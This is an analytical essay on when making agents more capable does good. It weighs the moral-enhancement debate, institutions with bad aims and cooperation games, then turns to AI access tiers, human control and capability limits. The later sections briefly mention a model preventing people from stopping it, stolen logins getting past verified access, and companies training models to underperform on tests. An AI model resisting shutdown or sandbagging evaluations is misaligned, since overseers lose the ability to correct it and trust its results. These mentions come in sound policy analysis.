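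The two sides first disagree about whether harming is easier than helping. Persson and Savulescu had cited the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, where a gunman killed 32 people, and remarked that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives as quickly. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, who saw smoke coming from another passenger's seat on a flight to Detroit in December 2009, jumped on the man and helped stop him from setting off a bomb on a plane carrying 290 people. Harris adds that giving 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps would take about as long as the shooting did.

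Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save those lives only because someone else had put them in danger. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. This is a good answer about how often people *could* do harm, but the rule depends on how often they do it, and hardly any drivers steer into crowds. Their argument supports using a large number for the harm one bad person can do, but doesn't show how many bad people there are.

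They also compare a life to a house of cards. Removing one card is enough to bring it down, but keeping it up takes all or most of the cards. They infer that a killer is responsible for the loss of a victim's whole future, while a rescuer can claim only part of the credit for the future of the person saved. This is less convincing because, by their own definition, an act benefits someone if it leaves her better off than she would have been without it. If a woman has 40 good years ahead of her, someone who stops her murder gives her all 40 years that the murderer would have taken.

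Their strongest case is what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. No rescue could do an equal amount of good, because preventing one catastrophe today doesn't prevent another tomorrow. If defenders have a 99.9% chance of preventing such a catastrophe each year, their chance of succeeding for 1,000 years in a row is only about 37%. Defence that is good enough against shootings may therefore be far too weak against an irreversible disaster.

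Harris's main reply is that while people wait for moral enhancement, others die of diseases that faster science might have cured. He also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that in a "global village" an incompetent person could cause a disaster without meaning any harm. Better thinking might prevent such a disaster, or an asteroid strike, when better motives would not. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is dangerous, and answer that they consider moral enhancement necessary for safety but not sufficient.

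The argument about delaying cognitive enhancement depends heavily on the numbers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a ten-year delay would cause 50,000 extra deaths a year, or 500,000 in total, but would also halve a 1 in 10,000 risk of a disaster that kills eight billion people. Halving that risk would save 400,000 lives on average, so delay would do slightly more harm than good. If the original risk were 1 in 1,000, delay would save four million lives on average, far more than would be lost. Nobody knows the real risk well enough to choose between these figures.

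Persson and Savulescu say that technological progress may have been for the worse overall since people gained the means to cause Ultimate Harm around the middle of the twentieth century, and that this will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. But they don't recommend delay, because there is almost no chance of getting rid of the weapons and the search for moral enhancement itself needs science. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, had raised this dependence as an objection, since scientific progress sped up by cognitive enhancement could allow people to improve themselves morally. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue similarly that holding back cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu avoid the objection by supporting both kinds of enhancement.

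Harris disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about whether clearer thinking improves people's goals. Harris points out that racial prejudice usually rests on false beliefs about a group, which education can correct. He credits education, public disapproval and law with greatly reducing racism over the past century. Persson and Savulescu accept that education helps, but say that realising racism is false doesn't remove every hostile reaction. They suspect that some apparent tolerance disappears when resources become scarce, and cite the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

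Harris helps their case by admitting that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Someone who knows what is right and fails to do it needs a stronger motive more than another argument. But Harris also has a good reason to distrust direct changes to people's emotions. Anger at a torturer is part of caring about his victims, and a drug that reduced aggression might reduce that anger too. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, an overview of the debate, quotes him as saying that people who claim to act morally must be ready to give reasons, and that "I just felt like it" would never be enough.

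Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, answer that effective moral bioenhancement would depend on moral reasoning rather than replace it. They also defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. It would leave an expulsion organiser's goals and intelligence unchanged but stop him from organising an expulsion. They think protecting victims justifies this loss of freedom. The rule applies to the machine too, since it would work extremely well if its predictions were right and its makers had good values, but if fanatics controlled it, they could decide which acts counted as atrocious.

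*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two are separate, arguing that anyone trying to improve a person's thinking must also aim at certain moral goods, because thinking well in the full sense depends on them. That may be true of a broad education, but it is much less plausible for a course on scheduling lorries, which would help someone organising an expulsion whether or not he learned anything about justice.

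Supporting better thinking in general, while restricting the few skills that are much more useful for attack than for defence, could narrow the dispute. Harris wants enhancement to help pilots, long-distance drivers and emergency medical staff stay alert. This would save lives and add little to a fanatic's abilities, since he could get much the same alertness by sleeping well, whereas expertise in making viruses more lethal would help him a great deal.

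### Institutions with bad aims

Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, has had a similar debate about institutions. Some members want to help governments, companies and charities make better decisions, for instance through forecasting. Others raise a version of the fanatic objection, that better decisions help only if the institution has good aims.

A rough way to score an institution is to multiply the worth of its aims by the quality of its decisions and by its power. Suppose a vaccination agency has aims worth +2 and an expulsion office has aims worth −3. Both have a decision quality of 0.4 and a power of 10, so the agency scores +8 and the office −12. A forecasting course that raises decision quality to 0.6 at either institution would raise the agency's score by 4 or lower the office's by 6.

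Offering both of them the course would therefore do harm on balance. Publishing it for anyone to use would do good only if the agency were more than one and a half times as likely as the office to adopt it. This could happen, because new methods often spread through professional networks, and the people promoting these methods mostly know other well-meaning people. But many harmful organisations adopt new methods faster than many charities do. Counting who adopts such tools would be more useful than citing examples.

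Power matters as much as the other two factors. A small country may make better decisions than a large one and still have much less effect on the world. A slight improvement in a powerful ministry with decent aims can do more good than a great improvement in an admirable charity, but misjudging the ministry's aims also does more harm.

An agent's aims may not be the ones it announces. A health insurer may say that it exists to keep patients well while it looks for excuses to refuse their claims. Better data analysis could help it find either patients who need treatment early or more claims to refuse. Before helping it, one would have to look at which employees it promotes and what it does when patients' interests conflict with its profits.

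Democracy raises the same problem. A better voting system makes a government follow its voters' wishes more closely, which is usually good if the voters are decent. But if most voters in a province want to expel a minority, a more accurate count of their preferences could make expulsion more likely. Courts and constitutional rights protect minorities partly by preventing the government from doing whatever the majority wants.

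Some people reply that most institutions do more good than harm. Companies that care only about profit still produce food and medicine, and few organisations exist to hurt anyone. This may well be true, but a few very harmful institutions could still outweigh the rest, as the 5% did in the example.

Better aims don't always lead to better results. A charity that stores its vaccines badly needs to make better decisions before it needs more devoted volunteers, who may otherwise do more harm by giving spoiled doses to more children.

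Helpers can also support one part of an institution instead of the whole. A government that expels people may have a competent vaccination office, and training that office's staff to keep vaccines cold would mostly help children. The risk is that the government will use money saved on vaccines to buy lorries for the expulsions, or reassign the newly trained staff to expelling people.

### When a cleverer opponent is better

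Even someone with bad goals can be easier to deal with if he is more intelligent. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how. Suppose the vaccination organiser and the expulsion organiser share a mountain road for ten weeks. Each week, they each get 3 points if both keep to the timetable and 1 point if both break it. If only one breaks it, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

A simple-minded expulsion organiser might only be able to keep to the timetable every week or break it every week. If he always kept to it, she could exploit him, so he always breaks it. Her best response is to break it too, and each gets 10 points over the ten weeks. A more intelligent organiser could keep to the timetable in the first week and then copy what she did the week before. If she keeps to it throughout, so does he, and each gets 30 points. She is better off with the more intelligent organiser because he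 can make cooperation worth her while.

But he also gains 20 points, and he may use the time he saves to expel more families, who have no part in the agreement. So before welcoming a cleverer opponent, one has to ask what he will do with his share of the gains and who will suffer for it.

Cooperation also depends on repeated dealings. In business, many deals happen only once or on terms that one side dictates, so a clever partner may cheat whenever nobody enforces the agreement. He may also keep his word for years and break it once he is strong enough to do without the other side. If the two sides want exactly opposite things, like the two officials with the rescue boats, they have nothing to trade.

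The argument is stronger for skills that prevent mistakes. Suppose a hostile nuclear state has a 2% chance each year of mistaking a military exercise for an attack and launching its missiles. Over 20 years, the chance of an accidental war is 33%. If better warning systems cut the yearly chance to 0.5%, the 20-year chance falls below 10%. The state's enemies would have good reason to help it get those systems, even if they despised its government. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, for a similar reason.

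### Mistaking intelligence for goodness

Applying the rule requires an estimate of *v*, which people may be tempted to guess from *c*. Myers and Everett tested this in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, which reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one study, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. They learned that experts had rated the agent's intelligence or morality as either extremely high or very low. They then guessed the other quality, along with how trustworthy and dangerous the agent would be. Participants expected more intelligent agents, both human and artificial, to be more moral.

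In another study, a breakthrough suddenly made the agent more intelligent. For Tom it was a pill, and for OmegaAI it was an advance in machine learning. Participants expected the AI's morality to improve much more than Tom's. Myers and Everett find this surprising because people depend on cooperation, which gives an intelligent person reasons to behave well that an AI may not have.

"More moral" could mean only better informed about morality. In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore had participants rate moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting which actions will have bad outcomes, separately from moral motivation, such as concern to avoid harm. They also asked participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal an agent has, which is close to Bostrom's meaning. In one of these studies, greater intelligence raised ratings of the AI's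 moral motivation by 1.07 standard deviations and of Tom's by 0.56. The effect on moral competence was larger, but participants also expected the more intelligent agents to care more about acting morally.

Part of this effect may arise because participants first read about an AI with very low intelligence, which they may have thought too simple to be motivated by anything. A very intelligent AI might then seem more concerned about harm only because it seems capable of having concerns. Comparing an AI as intelligent as an average person with a much more intelligent one would test this. The participants were also British, and they judged imaginary agents from short descriptions.

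Depending on the study, participants judged a more intelligent AI to be more dangerous, less dangerous or about equally dangerous. When participants in the final study directly rated how greater intelligence would change the AI, they said it would become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These judgments are compatible, since someone can trust a surgeon more than a student and still know that the surgeon could do more damage. The ratings suggest that people haven't completely overlooked the risk.

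Myers and Everett warn that this way of thinking could undermine itself. They attribute much of the good conduct of today's capable models to safety training. If people credit the models' intelligence instead, they may stop demanding that training, and the next models could be cleverer and worse behaved. Tests of released models have given conflicting results on how closely capability and good values go together, but the warning applies whenever buyers or regulators accept a high score on an intelligence test as evidence of safety, even if the correlation is weak.

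### Access to AI models

AI companies are already deciding who should get more capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes one model that the company offers in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

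This arrangement follows the rule fairly closely. Most uses of a model, such as writing ordinary software, do limited harm even when the user has bad intentions, so the company can offer them to everyone. Help with breaking into computers or handling dangerous viruses has a much lower break-even point. Fable's safeguards are meant to withhold such help from harmful users, but they also block some legitimate help for security workers and medical researchers. Mythos is meant to restore that help to those who pass the checks.

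A programme that limits a capable model to verified users depends on its checks and safeguards. If one misuse could cancel the good done by 1,000 legitimate users, the programme does more harm than good unless fewer than about one user in 1,000 is harmful. Verifying an organisation doesn't verify the goals of everyone who works there, and an attacker may steal an employee's login. The restrictions also achieve less if attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

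### Control over AI models

Screening users doesn't help if the model itself has bad goals. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct addresses this by ranking human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reported that models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

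The first example shows why control could be valuable. Suppose a new model has a 95% chance of being worth +1 and a 5% chance of being worth −30. Releasing it has an expected value of −0.55. If people can stop a harmful model in time nine times out of ten, the expected harm falls from 1.5 to 0.15, and the expected value rises to +0.80. Control is useful here because it doesn't require anyone to know the model's goals in advance, but it works only if the model's bad behaviour shows in time and the model can't prevent people from stopping it.

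But a model that obeys people can still do harm if they want it to. Someone organising an expulsion could shut down a perfectly controllable model whenever he liked, but he wouldn't want to. The code would therefore need to restrict what people may order a model to do, as well as set rules about obeying them. Those restrictions could conflict with human control if the person in charge tried to remove them.

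### Limits on capability

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This would keep *c* in the rule low while researchers try to improve *v* or at least find out what it is.

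Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. Suppose a model gives the actual next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, roughly as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

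Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), he argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to lead companies to use more reinforcement learning. Two models could predict text equally well, while one had also learned through rewards to carry out long projects. The limit would treat them the same, although the model that could carry out long projects could do far more good or harm.

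This is a strong objection to the measure, but using a better one could resolve it. A limit could also combine several measures, such as how long a project a model can finish alone and how well it can break into a defended network. Testers would have to check that companies weren't training models to do badly on the tests.

A limit on AI capability binds only the companies that accept it or that governments can force to comply. If careful companies stop at the limit and a reckless one continues, the average capability of AI systems may fall while the covariance between capability and good goals gets worse. The careful companies would also have weaker systems to defend against the reckless one. A limit is more likely to help if it covers every company near the frontier, or if the careful ones are far enough ahead to pause without being overtaken.
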